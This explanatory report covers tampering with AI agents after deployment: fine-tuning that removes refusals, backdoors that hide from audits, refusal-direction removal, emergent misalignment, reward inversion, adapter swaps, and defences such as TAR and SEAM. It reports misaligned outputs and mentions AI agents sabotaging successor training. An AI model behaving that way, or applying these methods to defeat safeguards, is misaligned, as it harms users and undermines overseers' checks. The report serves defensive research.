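# Tampering with deployed AI agents: how safety properties are altered after release, and what verification and certified components can guarantee

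## What can be changed after deployment, and by whom

An AI agent is a model together with the software that lets it use tools, keep memory and act. Companies test agents before giving them work such as writing code or moving money, and for some parts they can prove that a stated behaviour holds. Tampering is an unauthorised or hostile change made after these checks to the agent's weights, instructions, memory, settings or hardware. The results of the checks describe the agent as it was before the change, and how far they still apply depends on what was changed and who was able to change it.

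### The parts of an agent

The core of most agents is a large language model. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. The weights are stored in one or more large files. When the agent starts, the serving software copies them into the memory of a graphics processor or similar chip, and the model then runs from that copy. Some developers publish the files as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. Others keep the files on their own servers and sell access through an interface.

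According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a developer usually trains a model first on a very large body of text, which gives it broad abilities, some of them unwanted, and then trains it further to curb harmful outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Businesses do it for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model the style of their correspondence, but it can also remove the effects of the developer's safety training.

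Changing a system prompt requires no model training. The prompt consists of standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation or task. It is usually stored in a configuration file, a database or the source code, and the software sends it to the model each time. NIST gives an example of a system prompt that begins by telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant. The model receives these instructions through the same channel as outside material, such as an e-mail or a web page, so it can treat a sentence in an e-mail as an instruction from the operator. NIST compares this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command.

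The software around the model runs in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the loop as planning, choosing a tool, executing and updating the record until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Tools can include a browser, a code shell, e-mail and payments. Memory holds the conversation, intermediate results and sometimes notes from earlier tasks. Settings determine which model file to load and which tools the agent may call, with whose credentials and within what limits. They are normally stored in files on the host, the machine that runs the agent, and the software reads them at start-up or before an action.

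### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and sends payments through the company's bank. The agent must never pay more than $10,000 without approval from a member of the finance staff. This rule is a safety property, a stated behaviour that the agent must show or avoid. A specification, the precise statement to be tested or proved, would also have to settle what counts as approval and whether two payments of $6,000 to the same supplier on one afternoon count as one. The company tests the agent on several thousand invoices, and the rule holds on all of them.

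Someone could remove the approval requirement by fine-tuning the model until it accepts a supplier's own assurance as approval. A subtler change to the weights would add a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present: the agent pays any amount if the invoice carries a certain reference number, and otherwise behaves as it did in the test. The instructions and the agent's memory are easier to edit. Deleting one line from the system prompt may be enough, as may adding a note to memory that finance has cleared this supplier for the year. In the settings, an extra zero raises the approval threshold from 10,000 to 100,000, and a changed file path loads a different model under the old name. Hardware faults can also change the agent's behaviour, since a fault in a memory chip can alter the weights while the model runs and leave the file on disk unchanged.

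An attack can pass through several of these places. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes a malicious document that sways the agent's reasoning, persists in its memory and eventually triggers an unauthorised action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies attacks by layer, and one attack can belong to two layers, for example when a poisoned tool reply ends up in memory. It also separates compromises in place before the agent starts (altered model files, software packages and prompt templates) from interference with a running agent.

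*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that an altered model produces only a request, and that any effect depends on how the receiving system authorises and dispatches it. For example, if a bank requires a second signature on payments above $10,000, a backdoored agent's request to pay $48,000 will fail without that signature.

The company's clean test record is less reassuring than it looks. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts safety work with security work. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, mostly by accident, and can often estimate failure rates from past data. Security work protects the system from people who want to break it. An attacker who controls the route can trigger a fault on every run, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million runs. An attacker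 who tampers with the system can go further and create a new fault, about which the earlier test record contains no information.

### Who is in a position to change it

Much research on agents leaves out people with access to the machine an agent runs on. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that attackers can influence an agent only through untrusted inputs and that the underlying machines work as designed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) excludes anyone who can read and write the physical memory, or who has direct access to the host or its files. These assumptions are reasonable for studying prompt injection, in which attackers present hostile text as instructions, but they don't cover an intruder who edits the settings file.

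For tampering, what attackers can change matters more than what they know, although they are commonly classified by knowledge. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, associates full ("white-box") knowledge of a model with open-source release, insiders and leaks, and contrasts it with "black-box" attackers, who see only inputs and outputs. An attacker can know a model's weights without being able to change them, or change them without knowing them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read all its weights but cannot alter the copy in someone else's data centre. The attacker in *Invisible Hands* (2025) knows only the model's public architecture and never sees the deployed weights, but corrupts them in use by flipping bits in memory.

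| Adversary | Can read | Can write | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of downloaded weights | Every weight and the architecture | Their own copy, without restriction | A model that no longer refuses, or an altered copy for others to install |
| Insider at the developer | Weights, prompts, credentials, logs | Weights, system prompts, logging and other safeguards | A foreign service's interests, ideology, revenge, personal power |
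| Intruder on the host | Files, prompts and the model's intermediate values | Weights, prompts, memory, settings, code | Fraud, theft of data, a lasting foothold |
| Tenant sharing the hardware | Public facts about the model | A few bits of a neighbour's memory, through faults | Wrong or steered outputs, with the stored file intact |
| Someone with the machine in hand | Storage and, with suitable equipment, memory | Storage, memory, firmware, the chips themselves | The intruder's aims, and a way round protections that assume an intact machine |
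| Supplier of content or add-ons | Public code and tool names; seldom private data | Documents, web pages, tool replies, plug-ins, published model files | An agent that obeys or remembers the supplier's instructions |
| Another AI agent | Shared messages and memory, and whatever its credentials open | The same, and code or settings if it maintains the system | Its own goals, or those of whoever has compromised it |

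One person can move between rows. For example, someone who downloads weights and republishes an altered copy becomes a supplier. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* lists a malicious maintainer, someone who hijacks a publishing account, and someone who intercepts files between a download mirror and the user as attackers with that kind of write access. These attackers can't see the victim's private data or the queries and outputs after installation, so they must build in any behavior they want beforehand. For open releases, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to assess a whole range of modified variants instead of a single deployed system.

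An intruder on the host machine has the most options. *TensorCommitments* (2026) assumes an adversary on a compromised serving machine who can alter the weights, the prompts or the values passing between the model's layers, but cannot break the cryptography. An attacker who only supplies content from outside has far fewer options. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), such an attacker may infer the agent's current task from its visible actions but typically cannot read other users' stored data or the exact security policy. Even so, a poisoned memory entry can extend the attack into later sessions.

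Insiders can tamper with an agent using access they already have. Dehghantanha notes that an insider could plant instructions in the system prompt, or turn off logging and sandboxing (the isolation of tools from the rest of the machine) to make a later attack possible. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on frontier systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as business. They also count misaligned AI agents among the threat actors, because AI companies already use models to write code and intend to use them for research. A model with its own goals would then have many chances to interfere with its successor's training.

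Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers, and they leave ordinary criminals off their main list, reasoning that ransomware and theft pay better. That ranking probably does not apply to an agent with a payment tool. Banerjee and Aarne are writing about compromising frontier models that whole governments use, which is a large, technically demanding project with an uncertain financial return. An attacker who alters the invoice agent gets money directly, and Dehghantanha does list fraud as one of seven goals of attacks on agents, alongside data theft, wasting resources and gaining a lasting foothold.

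### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security has traditionally protected confidentiality, which keeps sensitive information secret; integrity, which keeps data and systems authentic and uncorrupted; and availability, which keeps them working when needed. The invoice agent loses confidentiality if a thief copies the suppliers' bank details, availability if it pays nobody for a day, and integrity if someone alters it and it makes an unapproved payment of $48,000. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three in AI. Companies guard against outages because they cost revenue, and the research organisation RAND has a framework for addressing the theft of weights, but integrity has no equivalent.

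For generative AI, NIST adds a category called misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions the owner placed on a system's outputs. Removing the refusals from a downloaded model fits better there than under integrity in the usual sense, because nobody else's service has changed, even though the model's weights have changed and it has lost the safety property.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes the model less capable, less reliable or slower, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. If sabotage causes an invoice agent to misread amounts, the accounts department will notice within days. Subversion may go undetected for a long time if the agent mishandles only the invoices from one shell company. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias one of the milder forms of subversion because repeated questioning on sensitive subjects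 reveals it. Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay inactive during evaluation. The worst form, in their view, would be a "secret loyalty", where the model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger.

They regard poisoned training data as the main route to both. An outsider can plant material on public websites and hope that a developer collects it. In an Anthropic study they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Poisoning the later, smaller training sets usually requires an insider but allows more precise work. All this happens before the finished model is checked, so it falls outside tampering as defined above. The two can be combined, though. Banerjee and Aarne mention that an attacker could swap in a system prompt containing the trigger for an existing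 backdoor.

Banerjee and Aarne place direct changes to weights lower on their list because they expect defenders to spot them. Setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model measurably worse than its saved checkpoints. But these are crude forms of sabotage, and a short fine-tuning run towards a chosen behaviour may leave neither sign. Comparing the model with a checkpoint also helps only if a defender has the checkpoint and makes the comparison. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a bad model elsewhere and replaces the good one with it.

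### The attacker's problem

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) considers only changes to a model's weights. A defender releases a model with a safeguard, and an adversary with unrestricted access to the weights alters them to make a safety score as low as possible within a compute limit, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. The limit excludes adversaries willing to use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since they could train a model without safeguards from scratch. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) limits access as well as compute. The provider protects a safety-critical subset of the weights, and the attacker can train only the rest.

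A low safety score is not enough by itself. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, count an attack as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests while its general abilities largely survive, and in their main experiments they allow a relative drop of at most 10% on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the search for the best attack turns up models that score as harmful and may have lost the competence to help anyone do harm. (With the condition in force, they still found a highly effective attack on each of the 21 open-weight models they tried.)

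The same form fits a whole agent once the choice of changes is wider. Let *A* be the agent as checked, and let *A* with the subscript δ be the agent after a change δ. The attacker wants

$$\min_{\delta \in D} \; S(A_\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\delta) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad U(A_\delta) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,U(A).$$

*D* is the set of changes that the attacker's access permits. The owner of a downloaded copy can alter the weights in any way, a tenant on shared hardware can change a few bits, and a supplier of documents can insert some text. *S* is the safety score, *C* is the money, computing or effort that the change requires, and *B* is the budget. *U* measures usefulness, such as the share of ordinary invoices that the agent pays correctly, and ε is the loss of usefulness that the attacker will accept, which is 0.10 in the experiments of Hossain and colleagues.

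If *S* is the share of over-limit invoices on which the agent waits for approval, a backdoor tied to one reference number barely changes it, even though the thief needs only one payment. A better score for this property uses the worst case, so that *S* is 1 if the agent would wait on every over-limit invoice and 0 if there is any it would pay without approval.

Keeping a tampered agent useful can also help hide the tampering. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats stealth as a separate constraint on the attacker, requiring the change to be small or similar to the original by some measure. Whether an attacker needs stealth depends on who owns the copy being changed. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) observes that a backdoor planted before release must stay hidden, while someone who fine-tunes a released model for harmful ends has nobody to hide from.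 The company's invoice agent has already been deployed, but the attacker must still hide the change because the agent belongs to the victim, who may inspect it at any time.

### Preventing, detecting and surviving a change

A defender can try to prevent the change, detect it, or ensure that the safety property holds despite it.

Locks and access controls prevent tampering by shrinking the set *D*. A tamper-resistant model aims to raise the cost *C* by making changes that defeat the safety property difficult or resource-intensive. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of harmful training pushes the model past a threshold of acceptable harm, from weak resistance, where doing so takes more training steps than the attacker has the resources to run. For open-weight models, the defender has to build in this resistance before release.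 Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that operate during or after fine-tuning only work if a provider controls the fine-tuning, which no provider does when people fine-tune a model on their own computers.

A tamper-evident system lets somebody detect a change but doesn't prevent it. For example, the company could compare the model file with a trusted fingerprint each morning. This check would reveal a swapped file, though perhaps only after the money has been sent, and it would miss a fault that exists only in the chip's memory. Tamper evidence doesn't help against people who alter their own downloaded copy, because only they would be alerted.

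Whether a guarantee survives a change after deployment depends on its trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the stored secrets, the index of company documents and the software that isolates tools, even though he also wants other software to validate the model's output. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* is stricter, arguing that the model should not be trusted at all. Just as an operating system should stay secure when a user falls for a phishing email, an agent's security mechanisms must keep working when its model is compromised.

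On the stricter view, a payment service should enforce the $10,000 limit by checking each transfer for a recorded approval, regardless of the model's output. The model's weights are then no longer part of the trusted computing base for this property, so fine-tuning the model does not let an attacker transfer $48,000 without approval. The trusted computing base still includes the payment service, the approval record and the keys that authorise transfers. If all of these are on the same host as the agent, an intruder with administrator rights there can change them too.

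## How further training or editing removes or reverses safety behaviour

Someone who can change a model's weights rarely has to teach it anything new to make it comply with harmful requests. Safety training makes a model likely to refuse requests for malicious code or a fraud plan, but the ability to produce them remains in the network from pretraining.

Refusal is a fairly shallow change to a model. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token depends on those before it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. An answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with agreement usually goes on to help, so a small change to how answers begin can make the model help with requests it would otherwise refuse.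 The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the initial training data prevents misuse more robustly. This fits the same explanation, since a model that never learned the material has less for an attacker to extract.

Changing the weights can have four different effects. The last column of the table shows how each might appear in the invoice agent, which must not pay more than $10,000 without approval.

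| Change | What the altered model does | How the invoice agent might behave |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Complies with requests it used to decline, and otherwise works much as before | Pays $48,000 when a supplier asks it to skip approval |
| Inserting a backdoor | Behaves as before unless a trigger appears | Skips approval only for invoices with one reference number |
| Shifting values broadly | Gives harmful or hostile answers on subjects the new training never covered | After training on bad accounting advice, also lies to staff about what it has paid |
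| Inverting an objective | Works towards the opposite of its goal, with its skill intact | Puts the least trustworthy suppliers first in the queue |

### Removing refusals with a few examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little training it takes to undo a chat model's refusals. They tested Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only as paying customers, by uploading training examples to OpenAI, which ran the training and kept the weights to itself.

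Their first set of examples paired harmful requests with answers that complied. After fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 different harmful instructions, covering 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 then graded the replies from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst grade.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
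|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples encouraging obedience, none harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each test used a different system prompt, and the obedience row gives the highest rate across several training lengths.)

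The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. OpenAI screened customers' training data but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. A stricter filter might have caught them, since GPT-4 recognised all 100 as harmful when the researchers asked it. The obedience examples are harder to filter because they contain nothing objectionable, and GPT-4 did not flag them. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publishing, so the company's defences may have changed since.

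The last two rows involve no attacker. Businesses customise models with data like Alpaca and Dolly, and one pass of training on either dataset made both models noticeably less safe. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may partly lose the effects of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. Safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, which is a problem for a company whose agent handles payments. If that company fine-tunes the agent on its own correspondence, it should repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if it trusts everyone involved.

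Qi and colleagues also built a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through the same customer interface. On the 330 instructions as written, the altered model's harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%. With a short trigger phrase added to each instruction, the rate rose to 63.3%. An auditor who tested the model only without the trigger phrase would probably have approved it. Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors.

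These results are for models from 2023, and developers have had time to improve. But open-weight models still seem easy to alter, judging by the attacks Hossain and colleagues ran in 2026.

### Refusal as a direction inside the network

While a model processes text, each layer produces lists of thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern of change that raises some of these numbers and lowers others in fixed proportion. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each chat model they studied that largely determined whether it refused.

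Researchers changed whether models refused requests by removing or adding a particular direction in their activations. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the activations' component along that direction, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights has the access to its internals that this attack requires, and the attacker doesn't need to show the model any examples of harmful answers.

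Later work found a more complicated mechanism. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each set had its own direction, and some components of refusal remained after removing one direction. The paper also found a core that the different kinds of refusal share, which may explain why a single direction worked so well in the earlier experiments.

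*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates refusing a request from recognising it as harmful. The two correspond to different directions in the model's activations, and the activations can still mark a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed the refusal. A monitor that reads the activations might therefore catch some requests that the model no longer refuses, provided the defender controls the machine and the attacker hasn't also altered the harmfulness signal.

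### Narrow training that shifts behaviour broadly

In a study first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能* ("Artificial intelligence"), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

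Matched control datasets did not produce the misalignment, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested correct and incorrect answers in eight further subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, with 6,000 questions in each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment on average than obvious ones. For health advice, making a quarter of the answers in the dataset incorrect was enough to cause misalignment.

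Emergent misalignment is distinct from losing the habit of refusal. Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so the effect cannot simply be a loss of that training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that emergently misaligned models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard test of such requests. A company that tests its agent only with harmful requests could therefore miss the misalignment.

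Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. From its first training data, a model learns to write in the voice of many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make that advice more probable, and the model then shows their other behaviour too. To test this, the researchers broke the model's activations down into about 2.1 million recurring features and looked for those that had grown stronger after fine-tuning. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

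*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this account with similar experiments on four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

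The persona account doesn't explain why a model doesn't learn only to write bad code. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the broad version is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, so a company is unlikely to foresee such effects by reading through its training data. The shift also affects some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the original model's activations, before any fine-tuning, to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five network locations most involved recurred in every fine-tuned version it examined.

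*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual score does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 20% figure therefore applies only to one set of questions and one scoring method. It also measures answers in conversation, and an agent with a payment tool might do better or worse.

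A good score after brief corrective training may be a poor guide to how a model will respond to the next change. Wang and colleagues used just 120 examples of secure code to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused, apart from one ambiguous answer. Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery, after about 40 examples of good financial advice, but then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again.

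### Inverting an objective

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows how small a change can reverse what a model aims for. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a piece of text in ways that people would rate highly. A second model, the reward model, learned from human ratings to predict the score of each continuation. The training program should have maximised

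$$r - \beta K,$$

where *r* is the predicted rating, *K* measures how far the text has drifted from what the original model would have written, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Without the penalty, a model may find nonsense that happens to score well.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and together the two errors kept the model close to natural language. In effect the program maximised

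$$-r - \beta K.$$

GPT-2 therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished.

The GPT-2 mistake was an accident during training, before deployment. An intruder who wanted the same result would need access to the training code and enough computing power for a training run. They would not have to collect harmful examples, because the developer's own ratings already show in detail what to avoid. The edit could be a few characters in a large codebase.

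Training data can also invert a reward model, so that it prefers harmful answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject and tested them on eight. After training on finance, a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred the harmful answer in at least 90% of the test pairs in every subject, including law, sport and home safety. Llama models fine-tuned directly on the same pairs changed less, favouring the harmful answer in 46% to 80% of pairs, depending on the subject and training method, compared with 13% to 47% before. For Qwen3-8B, the figure never went above 49%. The language-model figures show which of two prepared answers the model assigns a higher probability, which is weaker evidence than what it would write when asked. An inverted reward model may be the more serious problem, since a developer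 who used one would reward harmful answers throughout the next model's training.

### Small add-on files

Fine-tuning a large model in full means storing a new copy of all its weights. A low-rank adapter, often called a LoRA, avoids this by putting the change in a small separate file. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. Take one matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It contains

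$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

numbers, about 16.8 million. The adapter leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a full table of 4,096 by 4,096, so the adapter can alter every entry of the original. The file, however, needs to hold only

$$4{,}096 \times 8 + 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$$

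numbers, 256 times fewer than *W*. The price of this saving is that the entries cannot all change independently. The number 8 is the adapter's rank, and it limits the change to combinations of eight basic patterns.

Emergent misalignment requires an even smaller change. Rao and colleagues reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by training a single rank-1 adapter while the base weights stayed frozen. For a matrix of the size above, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers. Turner and colleagues, as cited by Wang and colleagues, used the same approach in 14-billion-parameter models and reached a misalignment rate of 40%, while 99% of the answers remained coherent. An altered model can therefore write fluently enough that users notice nothing wrong with its writing.

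In the invoice company, an attacker could place an adapter next to the original model and change the setting that determines which files the agent loads. A morning check that compared the base file with its trusted fingerprint would find no difference. To catch the change, the company would also have to check the adapter and the setting. (The attacker could instead merge the adapter into the weights and save a single new file, but the fingerprint of the base file would then no longer match.)

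### How widely altered models circulate

Many people remove the refusals from models and publish the results, usually under the label "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, often made by other people so that the models could run on ordinary computers. Producing an altered model required some knowledge of a network's internals until late 2025, when an automated tool appeared. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

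Other counts differ, partly because researchers search for different words and treat copies differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, gathered 17,104 candidate models from Hugging Face and, by 10a Labs' account, identified about 11,000 as uncensored. Alteration does not always work completely. In a third survey that 10a Labs cites, 8,608 models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

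Copying makes altered models hard to withdraw. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies of its work remain elsewhere. Removing an original model has even less effect, because each original has on average 2.4 compressed copies, often under other people's accounts and sometimes on other sites.

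10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that includes tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. GPT-5 sorted the Hugging Face entries, and nobody checked the classifications against human judgement, so the counts are approximate. They also exclude private projects and several other sites.

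We can also learn little from a public project about who used it or whether anyone was harmed. The evidence of misuse is stronger for image generators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

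## Models trained to resist alteration

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can use access controls to prevent tampering. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, so any protection must already be in the weights. Ordinary refusal training is too shallow to provide that protection, so researchers have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards keep working even if an attacker can retrain every weight.

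### Rehearsing the attack during training

A prominent attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. It assumes the compute-limited attacker described earlier.

Training starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering, and runs two nested loops. The inner loop copies the current weights, picks an attack from a prepared set and fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Tracing how every original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack may not be feasible, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights and applies the correction calculated for the attacked copy to the original weights.

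In symbols, the defender looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here *a*(θ) is the model after an attack *a* from the set 𝒜. The first term averages a penalty that is high when the attack has worked. The second term keeps the model useful by penalizing the sum of its error in predicting ordinary text and the squared distance between its activations and those it had before this training began. The two λs set the weight of each term.

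Earlier work had used a penalty meant to keep the attacker's training error high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell back, so a patient attacker would still have succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions widely over the possible next tokens, which blocked the simulated attack from start to finish.

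The tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that uses related subjects as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model that guesses at random would score about 25% on it.

| Subject | No defence | Best rival method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
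| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

By these figures, TAR looked like the first safeguard to withstand serious retraining, but it also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. The version that protected refusals was much less effective. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was inconsistent at resisting small add-on adapters and some training settings that it had not been trained against.

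### Models that break when someone retrains them

An attacker can train a self-destructing model, but the training ruins it. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 for an older kind of language model. Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced a recent version called SEAM in 2025, and Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain it in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

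Fine-tuning works by following gradients. The gradient of an error is the direction in weight space in which that error rises fastest, so training takes small steps the opposite way. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient for ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a step of size η to get better at harmful answers changes the error on ordinary answers by roughly

$$-\eta \; g_b \cdot g_h.$$

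In most models, nothing makes these two gradients oppose each other, so an attacker can train the model to give harmful answers without making it worse at other tasks. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposing directions. The product *g*ᵦ · *g*ₕ is then negative and the change in error is positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also trains the model directly against giving harmful answers and on examples of safe refusals.

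The formula is an approximation for small steps close to the released weights. It also describes only an attacker who follows gradients. An attacker who edits the weights another way never triggers the damage.

### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM both start from a model already trained on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the material before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using a keyword list to flag documents on biology with possible weapons uses. In the strictest version, they deleted everything flagged, or 8.4% of the main training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed part of the flagged material and restored what looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and they saw no loss of unrelated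 abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with full access to the weights, fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. This was the largest attack of its kind that they could find in the literature, but it would be a modest expense for a company or a state.

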